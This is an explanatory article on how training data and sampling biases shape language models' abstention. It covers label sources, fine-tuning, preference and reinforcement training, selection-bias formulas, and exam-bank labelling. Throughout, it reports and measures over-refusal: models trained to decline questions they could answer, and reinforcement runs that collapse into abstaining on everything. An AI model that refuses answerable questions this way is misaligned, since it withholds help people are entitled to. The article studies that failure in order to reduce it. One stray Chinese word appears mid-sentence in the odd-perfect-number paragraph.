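# Sources and Sampling Biases in Training Data for Model Abstention

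## What "unknown" means and how models are trained to abstain

A large language model abstains when it declines to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses this definition and places hedged or partial refusals on the same spectrum. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can do this even when it lacks the facts, and it then tends to produce a fluent, specific and false answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

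Developers usually train models to abstain using questions labelled "known", which the model should answer, or "unknown", on which it should abstain. From many such examples the model learns a rule for separating the two, called the learned boundary. That rule depends on which questions are in the dataset. Questions included because an annotator gave up on them, or because they sat unanswered on a website, may differ systematically from those people ask a chatbot (sampling bias), and the model can learn these differences as well as when to abstain. Some of the problems start before the questions are collected, because the word "unknown" covers several conditions.

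### Unknown to the model, to the text, to everyone

A question with an accepted answer is unknown to a model if the model does not reliably give that answer. For example, a minor composer's birth year is listed in a music dictionary, but a particular model may not reliably give it. *Why language models hallucinate* reports that an open-source model gave three different wrong dates for one author's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

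A question is unsupported when the text supplied with it does not contain the answer. Wen and colleagues give the example of "Who moved to Hollywood in 2004?" paired with a passage about a move that year to Holyrood, in Edinburgh. A question is unsolved when no one is known to have the answer. A standard example is whether any odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 is. Mathematicians have long listed this as an open problem.

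*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, formally defines two kinds of unknown knowledge. Let $Q_k$ be the set of question-and-answer pairs that express a piece of knowledge $k$, and $P_\theta(a|q)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$. The knowledge is "model-specific unknown" if $P_\theta(a|q) < \epsilon$ for every pair in $Q_k$, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. It is "model-agnostic unknown" if $Q_k$ is empty because no human has an answer. Some knowledge falls between known and unknown because the model produces it under one phrasing of the question and misses it under another. Nobody can try every phrasing, so some facts that a model could have produced will be labeled unknown.

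That scheme leaves out unsupported questions because it covers only what a model has stored, not the material it is given. *Twin Worlds* (2026) does distinguish queries that exceed a model's knowledge from queries that exceed the available evidence. Wen and colleagues instead group reasons to abstain by whether they lie in the query, the model's knowledge or human values (mostly harmful requests, which are a separate subject). They put both unsupported and unsolved questions under the query. This grouping makes sense because those two labels hold for every model, while "unknown to the model" depends on the model as well as the question and can change with the next version.

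Two other kinds of question call for abstention because of a problem in the question rather than a gap in anyone's knowledge. A false-premise question assumes something untrue. For example, a grading prompt in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) includes a question about leopards' wings, to which the right reply is that leopards have none. An underspecified question omits something the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. It distinguishes such gaps in context from gaps in intent, where it is unclear what the user meant to ask. Unlike an unsolved question, the prednisone question could be answered if the user gave more detail.

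The boundaries between these kinds are not always clear. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", a question about an invented book, as an example of a limit in the model's knowledge. It looks more like a false premise under the definitions in *AbstentionBench*, because even a better-informed model would have no author to name.

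Models' behaviour suggests that the distinction matters to them. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often 2025 models abstained when they should have, and the results ranged from nearly always on a set of unanswerable general questions to nearly never on a set of medical ones. The kinds of question are less distinct in a model's internal activations. Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the part that calls for abstention, and computed the average difference in activations between the two questions in each pair. Adding this difference to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it abstain more, and a difference computed from one kind of question also shifted abstention on the others. Training on one kind could therefore well affect abstention on the others, although the experiment steered an already trained model and did not test training.

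### Where the labels come from

Developers can get labels by testing the model on exam or quiz questions and marking the ones it misses, which identifies what is unknown to that model. They can also use questions that an expert or annotator declined to answer. Strictly, a refusal shows only that the person couldn't answer with the time and materials available. If the task was to find the answer in a document, as in QASPER, a dataset where experts look for answers in computer science papers, a refusal marks the question as unsupported. Without a document, a refusal is weak evidence that the question is unsolved if it comes from a leading specialist, and evidence of very little if it comes from a crowd worker.

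The remaining source is archives, either of unanswered questions or of documents. Collections of unanswered questions are used to find unsolved ones. SelfAware, for example, draws on sites such as Quora, and human annotators mark which questions nobody can answer. To create unsupported questions, a developer can pair a question with a document that lacks the answer, or cut the answer out, as MuSiQue does by removing the supporting paragraphs.

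Whether the composer's birth year counts as unknown depends on the source of the data. In a question bank, it can be unknown for one model and known for another. A musicologist with a dictionary would answer the question, while a crowd worker who isn't allowed to look anything up would decline. In a document archive, the answer is known if the passage gives the composer's dates and unknown if it describes the operas but omits the dates. An archive of open problems would not contain the question.

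The question of whether an odd perfect number exists gets almost the opposite results. An ordinary quiz bank can't include it because there is no answer to put in the key. A mathematician declines to answer yes or no because she knows the field. An archive of open problems marks it unknown for every model. But if the question is paired with an encyclopedia article on perfect numbers, the label may change to known, since the article says the问题 is open and an annotator can copy that sentence as the answer. The ideal reply to the composer question is "I don't know", while the ideal reply here is "nobody knows", which requires knowing that the problem is open. Under the grading prompt with the leopards, both replies count as the same abstention.

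Labels that mark a question as unsolved can also become outdated. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A dataset from that August that marks the question unknown now trains models to abstain on a question that apparently has an answer. In November, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it is not obvious how to label a question while experts are still checking the proof.

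### How labelled questions train abstention

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on written replies. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *Purging the Gray Zone*. The model first answers every question in a training set. The target reply is the correct answer for questions it got right and "I don't know" for questions it got wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the target replies more probable. An, Lou and colleagues object that a lucky guess gets a question counted as known and a badly formatted answer gets one counted as unknown, so the model trains on contradictory examples near the boundary. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuned models refused too often, and the studies they survey disagree on whether the ability to abstain carries over to new domains.

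Preference training uses pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. For an unknown question, "I don't know" is marked as better than a wrong answer; for a known question, the right answer is marked as better than "I don't know". A common algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. This can correct the over-caution that fine-tuning causes, but too many pairs that favor abstention can bring it back. This seems to have happened in *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its DPO pairs marked "I don't know" as better than incorrect answers on questions beyond the model's knowledge. The trained Llama model's accuracy on one test set was 69.6%, against more than 87% for the other methods, which the researchers attribute to over-abstention. If those were the only pairs, none trained the model to prefer a correct answer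 to "I don't know".

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ then scores $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so abstaining scores better when $p$ is below one half. A larger penalty for wrong answers raises this threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, derive the threshold for test scoring, and the same arithmetic applies here: if a wrong answer loses $L$ points, answering scores better than abstaining only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3, the model should be at least 75% sure before it answers. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets $L$ to 0, so it always favors guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual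 Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining in experiments, and there too the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

This training uses the answer key and the model's own success rate, so nobody has to write "unknown" labels, but the choice of questions still determines what the model practices on. On four question sets, without access to documents, Wei and colleagues' Qwen model at first averaged 22.7% right and 61.4% wrong. Fine-tuning on refusals reduced wrong answers to 11.3% but also reduced right answers to 9.8%. Reinforcement learning gave a much better tradeoff, with 12.9% wrong and 18.6% right.

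It is less clear how dependable that bargain is. Wei and colleagues use an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) found that the same three rewards often led models to abstain on every question. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all score 0, so none beats the average and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory that predicts such collapses. In *KARL*, the groups that mattered most for abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Very hard questions should produce such groups, so a question bank with many of these questions probably makes the collapse more likely.

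A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations without changing the model. It typically reads them at the last word of the question, before the model has written anything. In the version An and colleagues describe, the activations form a vector $\mathbf{x}$ and the probe computes $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, with $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ fitted to labelled questions. The surrounding software can replace the answer with a refusal when the score falls below a cutoff, and an operator can move the cutoff without retraining anything. An and colleagues instead use the probe to remove ambiguous training questions before fine-tuning. A probe still learns from the same labels, including any errors in them.

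### Measures

Suppose a trained model faces 100 questions, 60 with known labels and 40 with unknown labels.

| Label | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 42 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| Unknown | – | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| All | 42 | 16 | 42 | 100 |

The model gave 16 wrong answers, a rate of 16%. It attempted 58 questions and got 42 right, so its accuracy on attempted questions is 72%. Over-refusal, abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly, is 12 out of 60, or 20%. The over-refusal rate depends on how questions are labeled "known". If "known" means that this model answered correctly before training, as it does for An and colleagues, all 12 abstentions replaced answers the model could have got right. If it means only that an accepted answer exists, the model may have got some of the 12 wrong, and abstaining on those was sensible.

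Even the share of proper abstentions depends on the formula used. An and colleagues divide the 30 correct abstentions by the 40 unknown questions, which gives 75%. Wen and colleagues' formula also includes the 6 wrong answers on known questions in the denominator, as missed chances to abstain, which gives 30 out of 46, or 65%.

None of these numbers is enough on its own, because a model that declines every question makes no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Across all questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it got 24% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

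Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the model in the table assigned 90% confidence to 40 of its 58 attempts and got 32 of them right (80%), and assigned 60% to the other 18 and got 10 right (56%). The model is overconfident in both groups, by a weighted average of about 8 percentage points.

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random unknown question above a random known one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the score is just the model's decision, 1 for abstaining and 0 for answering. Of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible pairs, 30 × 48 = 1,440 are in the right order and 840 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 1,860/2,400, or 0.775. A graded score, such as a probe's output, can break those ties and raise or lower the AUROC. Wen and colleagues describe a different use of AUROC, for separating a model's correct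 answers from its incorrect ones, so AUROCs from different papers may not measure the same thing.

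## What sampling theory predicts for a skewed question set

A developer wants a model to abstain more readily on the kinds of question that are more often unknown. Let $x$ stand for the features the model can detect in a question's text, such as its topic, its wording or how obscure the names are, and let $y = 1$ for an unknown question and $y = 0$ for a known one. A 20% chance of being unknown means that one in five questions with the same $x$ is unknown. The target is $P(y=1 \mid x)$ among the questions people will ask.

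The training set holds only a selection of such questions. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, describes the selection with a third variable $s$, which is 1 for examples that reach the dataset and 0 for the rest. A model fitted to the dataset learns $P(y=1 \mid x, s=1)$ instead of the target. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(y=1 \mid x, s=1) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}\,P(y=1 \mid x)$$

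This is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't (20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25). Dividing the equation by its counterpart for known questions gives

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x, s=1)}{P(y=0 \mid x, s=1)} = \frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} \times r(x), \qquad r(x) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x, y=0)}$$

The factor $r(x)$ is how many times more likely an unknown question of this kind was to enter the dataset than a known one. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) derives the version for any number of classes, which would suit a dataset with separate labels for unsupported and unsolved questions.

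The formula describes a learner that fits its data perfectly. A real language model retains some behavior from earlier training and sees a limited number of examples, so its refusals may shift only part of the way toward what the formula predicts. Reinforcement learning is also affected by a skewed question set, because the model can only learn how often it fails on a kind of question from training questions of that kind.

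Selection does no harm if known and unknown questions were selected at the same rate within each topic. Even if the dataset has ten astronomy questions for every law question, $r(x) = 1$ and the learned rates are right. Zadrozny tested this kind of selection on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records about people, by making those under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. With logistic regression, which has the same form as the probes described above, the gap in error between biased and unbiased samples shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, got worse as the biased sample grew.

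Zadrozny concludes that, given enough data, selection on $x$ alone does not harm any learner that models $P(y \mid x)$ directly, as long as every kind of question has some chance of being selected. This also seems to require that the model can represent the true pattern. A linear probe that can't will fit best where the examples are densest, which depends on the selection.

### Changing only the class ratio

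Suppose 10% of real questions are unknown. A model that answered everything would rarely answer a question it should have declined, and *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) cites evidence that some models neglect a rare class. So the developer balances the dataset by keeping every unknown question and a random ninth of the known ones. The ratio of unknown to known questions rises from 1/9 to 1, and $r(x)$ is 9 for every kind of question.

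Suppose 45 questions look alike to the model, of which 9 are unknown and 36 are known. The true rate of unknown questions is 20%. The dataset keeps all 9 unknown questions but only about 4 of the known ones, so the model learns a rate of 9/13, or 69%. This sampling multiplies the odds that a question is unknown by 9, from 0.25 to 2.25.

If the model abstains when its score passes 50%, it will now decline any question whose true chance of being unknown is above 10%. It declines all 45 questions in the example, although it could have answered 36 of them. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold, answering only when at least 90% sure, when a wrong answer loses 9 points, so balancing the dataset has the same effect as setting a penalty of 9. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the general rule for converting a change in the number of training examples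 into a change of threshold. He advises leaving the training set alone and setting the threshold explicitly.

A training set can also contain too few unknown questions. Suppose a chatbot serves specialists and half of their questions are unknown, but only 10% of the questions in its training set were. The factor is now 1/9, so a question with a true 80% chance of being unknown gets a score of 31%, and the model answers it.

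Undoing the change is simple arithmetic if the developer knows the sampling rates. Phelps and colleagues give the formula for a learned score $\gamma$ when the developer has kept a fraction $\pi_0$ of the common class:

$$p = \frac{\gamma\,\pi_0}{1 - \gamma + \gamma\,\pi_0}$$

With $\gamma = 9/13$ and $\pi_0 = 1/9$, this gives 20%. In log-odds, the correction adds the constant $\log \pi_0$, so for a probe it means subtracting $\log 9$, about 2.2, from the intercept $b$ and leaving the weights unchanged. The correction is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model that writes "I don't know", because someone has to read off the probability of a refusal and apply a new cutoff outside the model. A product that only shows the user the most likely reply keeps the skewed threshold.

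The correction assumes, as Elkan states, that only the proportions of the two classes have changed. Known questions in the dataset must resemble known questions in use, and likewise for unknown questions. Deleting known questions at random preserves this resemblance, but deleting the ones that annotators found boring or taking all the unknown questions from one forum does not.

Invented questions are a less obvious violation. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) studied SMOTE, a method that enlarges a rare class by creating artificial examples between real ones. The constant correction that works for random deletion did not work for SMOTE, because the artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Liu studied tree-based classifiers on tabular data, which differ greatly from language models. Still, having a language model write extra unknown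 questions is closer to SMOTE than to random sampling, so a constant probably can't correct the effects of I-don't-know training on such questions either.

### When selection depends on topic and label

Now suppose the pool of real questions covers astronomy and law, with 700 known and 300 unknown questions in each. In the dataset, most of the astronomy questions come from a website's unanswered pages, and most of the law questions come from an exam with an answer key.

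| | Astronomy | Law | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions in the pool | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Unknown questions in the pool | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Known questions kept | 70 | 700 | 770 |
| Unknown questions kept | 300 | 30 | 330 |
| True share unknown | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Learned share unknown | 81% | 4% | 30% |

An unknown astronomy question was ten times as likely to be selected as a known one, while an unknown law question was only one tenth as likely. The model therefore learns to treat most astronomy questions as unknown and almost no law questions as unknown, although the true rate is the same in both subjects. A developer who checked the overall class ratio would find nothing wrong, because 330 of the 1,100 selected questions are unknown, the same 30% as in the pool.

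The distortion also changes how individual questions rank. If the sampling rates apply evenly within each topic, an easy astronomy question with a true 10% chance of being unknown gets a learned score of 53%, while a hard law question with a true 80% chance gets 29%. With a cutoff of 50%, the model declines the astronomy question, which it would probably get right, and answers the law question, which it would probably get wrong.

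The sampling makes topic a shortcut for predicting the label, so a classifier that relies on topic looks successful on held-out questions from the same dataset. For example, a classifier that sees only the topic and scores astronomy higher than law has an AUROC of 0.91 on the selected questions, but 0.5 in the original pool, where topic carries no information about the label.

Reweighting by topic doesn't help. Zadrozny's correction weights each example by $P(s=1)/P(s=1 \mid x)$, and *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) uses the same weights. In this example, these weights make the two topics count equally, as they do in the pool, but unknown questions still make up 81% of the astronomy weight. Both papers assume that selection is independent of the label once $x$ is fixed, but here it depends on the label. Correct weights would count each known astronomy question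 and each unknown law question ten times, and to choose them the developer would need the sampling rates for each label within each topic.

The selected questions don't reveal those rates. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) shows that, without outside information, selected data determine $P(y \mid x)$ if and only if $y$ is independent of selection given $x$. For example, a pool of 1,000 astronomy questions that was 81% unknown, sampled at a flat 37%, would also yield about 300 unknown and 70 known questions. The two pools require very different models but produce the same dataset, so a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't help.

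### Labels that exist only where someone answered

So far every question in the pool has had a label, whether or not it reached the dataset. Sometimes, though, a person's decision determines whether a label exists. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge jails him, the court never finds out whether he would have failed to appear. A model trained on court records therefore learns the failure-to-appear rate among released defendants.

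That rate can be wrong even for defendants with identical files, because judges see things that aren't in the files. Suppose 100 defendants look the same on paper, but 50 have relatives in the courtroom who will make sure they return. Of these 50, 10% would fail to appear, and the judge releases 40. Of the other 50, 40% would fail to appear, and the judge releases 10. The records then show 8 failures among 50 releases, or 16%, while the true rate for the whole group is 25%.

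Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges to compare a model with human judges despite the missing outcomes. The researcher starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, uses the model to select which of them to jail until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compares the failure rates. This works if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Contraction can be used to evaluate a model, but it does not supply the labels needed to train one.

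Research on selective labels concerns bail, loans, hiring and medical tests, so applying it to experts who decline questions is an analogy. In the bail example, the expert is like the judge, and attempting a question is like releasing a defendant. If she attempts the question, others can check her answer and find out whether the question was answerable, but if she declines, the record shows only that she declined.

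A developer can then discard the declined questions. The model then learns how often questions are unknown among those an expert thought worth trying, which usually underestimates the rate for all questions. Or the developer can mark every declined question unknown. Those labels record the expert's decision, so the model learns $P(\text{expert declines} \mid x)$. That probability also depends on her specialty, deadline and pay, none of which appear in the question. The analogy with bail is weakest here, because a court doesn't treat jailing a defendant as proof that he would have fled.

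Treating decisions as labels may be justified under stricter conditions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, do so only where experts almost always make the same decision. They train a model to predict the human decision. Where the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, they fill in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. Under this approach, a question might be marked unknown if nearly every qualified person would refuse to answer it, but one annotator's refusal would not be enough. The approach assumes that consistent experts are right, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that shared misconceptions can also produce consistency.

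They tried it on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They used only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. With the real labels, the filled-in cases made little difference, probably because staff ruled out few calls with high confidence. In a partly simulated version, where staff correctly ruled out many calls, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on those calls. Tests on investigated cases alone did not show the problem. A developer who evaluates abstention only on questions that experts attempted could miss a failure in the same way.

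Reweighting can't fill this gap, because a kind of question that every expert declines has no examples to weight. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) show in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that, without further constraints, all or none of the untested patients could have the disease. In their breast cancer data, 51% of the women had a mammogram and 3% of those were diagnosed. Those figures alone allow an overall rate from about 1.5% to about 50.5%. Balachandar and colleagues add a published figure of 2% for the whole population, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested. An outside estimate of how many questions are unknown would narrow the range for declined questions in the same way, but it would fix only their average, without identifying which ones are unknown.

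Missing answers are easier to recover than missing bail outcomes, because a developer can give a declined question to another expert, but nobody can go back and release a defendant to see what he would have done.

### Mislabelled questions

Labels can also be wrong on questions that entered the dataset fairly. Suppose annotators mark a known question unknown with probability $\alpha$ and an unknown question known with probability $\beta$. The model then learns

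$$P(\text{marked unknown} \mid x) = \alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,P(y=1 \mid x)$$

If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\beta$ is 20% for every kind of question, a true rate of 20% becomes a learned rate of 24%, and a true rate of 80% becomes 66%. The learned rates are closer together than the true rates, but they stay in the same order whenever $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1.

Errors that vary by topic are worse because they can reverse the order of two questions' scores, even when the developer draws both topics fairly. If annotators make no mistakes on law but give up on 40% of the answerable astronomy questions, an astronomy question with a true 10% chance of being unknown gets a score of 46%, while a law question with a true 40% chance gets 40%.

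Giving the model more information can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that, contrary to the common view, extra inputs can worsen a prediction. Its example is arrests used as a stand-in for crimes. Whether the police arrest someone depends on the neighbourhood as well as the person's behaviour, so a model given the neighbourhood can learn where the police make arrests. A statistician can leave the neighbourhood out, but a language model's developer cannot easily hide the topic of a question, because the model takes the whole question as input.

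### Threshold errors and ranking errors

These distortions cause two kinds of error. In a threshold error, the model correctly ranks questions from least to most likely to be unknown but abstains at the wrong point in the ranking. A changed class ratio causes threshold errors, as do labelling mistakes that are equally common everywhere. In a ranking error, the model puts questions in the wrong order, as with the astronomy and law questions.

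AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so a pure threshold error leaves it unchanged. Liu found a similar pattern across five datasets and two kinds of tree-based model. Randomly deleting examples of the common class raised the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.186, while AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 common examples for each rare one, calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395.

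Liu attributes that extreme result mainly to the tiny training set, about 50 examples, because a control model trained on another balanced sample of 50 did just as badly. But the control sample had the same altered class ratio, so the comparison can't show whether the size or the ratio was responsible. The selection formula predicts a large error from the ratio alone.

Recalibration repairs threshold errors by passing the model's scores through a curve fitted to labelled questions from actual use. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped logistic curve, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Phelps and colleagues prove that Platt scaling in its usual form, which takes the raw probability as input, cannot exactly undo a changed class ratio, even for an otherwise perfect model. Using the log-odds as input solves this, because a changed class ratio shifts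 the log-odds by a constant.

If a developer needs only a decision and not a probability, moving the cutoff is enough. Elkan recommends finding the cutoff by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank examples well but give probabilities that are too extreme. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* proves that, with enough data and under mild conditions, a cutoff chosen this way on suitable probability estimates gives the best achievable average of the classifier's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases.

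Recalibrating with a single rising curve cannot correct a ranking error. The easy astronomy question scored 53% and the hard law question 29%, and any such curve keeps the astronomy score at least as high as the law score. Recalibration can even hide the failure. Fitting isotonic regression to the scores of the crude classifier that sees only the topic, using questions from actual use, gives every question a score of 30%, because 30% of the questions in each topic are unknown. The classifier is then perfectly calibrated but cannot tell known questions from unknown ones.

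A separate curve for each topic would work in the original example, because the distortion within astronomy and within law is only a constant shift in log-odds. But the developer would have to know that topic was the problem. If the selection also depended on phrasing, length or the year someone posted the question, the scores within each topic would be in the wrong order too.

### What a developer would have to observe

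When the class ratio has changed, the missing number is the share of unknown questions in actual use. A developer can estimate it by labelling a random sample of users' questions, and sometimes without labelling any. *A Method for Inferring Label Sampling Mechanisms in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Rosset, Zhu and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way to use unlabelled data to estimate how sampling depends on the label. In a simple version, suppose 60% of the unknown questions in the dataset mention a year, and 20% of the known ones do. If 24% of users' questions mention a year, the share $b$ of unknown questions must satisfy $0.6b + 0.2(1-b) = 0.24$, so $b$ is 10%.

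Like the class-ratio correction, the calculation assumes that each class looks the same in the dataset as in use. Repeating the calculation with another feature partly checks this assumption. If question length implied that 25% of users' questions were unknown, something besides the class ratio would have to differ between the dataset and use.

Unlabelled questions are less useful when selection depends on topic and label together. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) notes that a large unlabelled sample from the true population can often reveal something about how a dataset is biased. In the astronomy and law example, such a sample would show that law makes up 66% of the dataset and only half of real questions, but not that nine tenths of the unknown law questions are missing.

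To find that out, the developer needs labels for a random sample within each topic. Labeling a hundred astronomy questions would estimate the true 30% rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, easily precise enough to show that a learned rate of 81% is wrong. Checking every combination of topic, phrasing and date would take far more labels. The developer could also use records of rejected questions, since Zadrozny notes that learning becomes feasible again if the developer knows what controlled the selection for every example, including those left out.

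Where labels depend on an expert's willingness to answer, the most direct approach is to have other experts try the declined questions. A cheaper design assigns questions at random to experts who differ in how readily they decline. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what this design can establish. Suppose a bold expert attempts 80% of the questions assigned to her, and those she finds to be unknown make up 16% of all her assigned questions. For a cautious colleague, the figures are 60% and 6%. Dividing the difference in unknowns found by the difference in questions attempted gives 10/20, an estimated unknown rate of 50%.

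That estimate describes the extra questions that only the bolder expert attempts. It applies to all questions only if the extra ones are, on average, as likely to be unknown as the rest. This is doubtful in the example, because only a tenth of the questions the cautious expert attempted were unknown. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong and derive upper and lower bounds for when those conditions don't hold.

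More labels of the same kind will not correct mislabelling, which requires better labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and that finding out will almost always require domain experts. A test set labelled by the same annotators would repeat their mistakes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar circularity in evaluation, where the available data come from the decision process that the new system is meant to improve. For the astronomy questions, the developer would need astronomers to recheck a random sample of questions with each label, since rechecking only the refusals would measure the damage from $\alpha$ but miss the unknown questions marked known.

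## Exam and quiz banks scored against the model

Exam and quiz questions come with answer keys, so a developer can test whether a model knows an answer by asking it, without anyone having to judge whether the question is answerable. The developer must still decide how many times to ask, what counts as a correct reply and how many correct replies amount to knowledge. Each of these decisions can change a question's label.

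### From answer key to refusal

The developer starts with a question bank such as TriviaQA, which has tens of thousands of trivia questions. The model answers each question several times, with some randomness in its word choice so that the replies can differ. A program grades the replies, usually by checking whether they contain the reference answer. The developer then sets a threshold, say five correct replies out of ten, and labels the questions that meet it "known". For each of these, one of the model's own correct replies becomes the training target. The remaining questions are labeled "unknown", with a stock refusal as the target.

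*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the dwarf who is a main character in *The Lord of the Rings*. The model correctly names Gimli in three of ten replies and otherwise gives wrong answers, such as Thorin Oakenshield from *The Hobbit*. With a threshold of five correct replies, the question counts as unknown to the model.

The developer could instead train the model on the right answer from the answer key. Yang and colleagues trained a comparison model this way. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly, the comparison model got 87.7% right, while a model trained to refuse questions it couldn't answer got 95.9%. The researchers suspect that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned teaches it to make things up.

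### Three founding versions

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked the model each question once and compared its reply with the answer key. Their question banks included ParaRel, which asks for simple facts such as a politician's nationality, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built an "Idk" dataset from TriviaQA, with separate labels for each model. They took ten replies per question and counted the question as known only if all ten were correct. Yang and colleagues also took ten replies per TriviaQA question but required only one to be correct.

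| | Zhang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question banks | ParaRel, MMLU and three others | TriviaQA | TriviaQA |
| Training questions | 2,448 to 10,000 per bank | 78,899 | 8,000 |
| Replies per question | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Known if | the reply is correct | all ten are correct | at least one is correct |
| Target for unknown questions | right answer, then "I am unsure" | refusal | refusal |

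In Zhang and colleagues' main method, the model always gives an answer and then adds whether it is sure, so it doesn't strictly learn to abstain. They also trained a version that replaces the answer with a refusal. On ParaRel, the refusing version of LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the test questions and got 87% of those right. The same model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, answered everything and got 67% right. Much of that gain comes from skipping hard questions, since the original model, before any fine-tuning, got 79% right on the questions the refusing version answered but only 42% on the whole test.

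Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat on 11,313 questions, 45% of them labelled known. After fine-tuning, the model answered 28.6% of all the questions correctly and declined another 46.2% that were labelled unknown. Together these make a "truthful rate" of 74.8%, compared with 66.9% for a model that was only instructed to say when it didn't know. But the fine-tuned model also declined 43% of the questions labelled known. Preference training with DPO reduced this over-refusal and raised the truthful rate to 77.9%. A model that refused every question would score 55%, which makes these rates look less impressive.

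Yang and colleagues reported much less over-refusal. After training with their basic method, LLaMA2-Chat-13B declined 47.7% of the questions that the original model had missed, excluding those the trained model got right, and 9.9% of the questions that the original had answered correctly. The two papers used models of different sizes and defined over-refusal differently, so 43% and 9.9% aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is in the direction expected from their thresholds.

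### How the threshold makes the label

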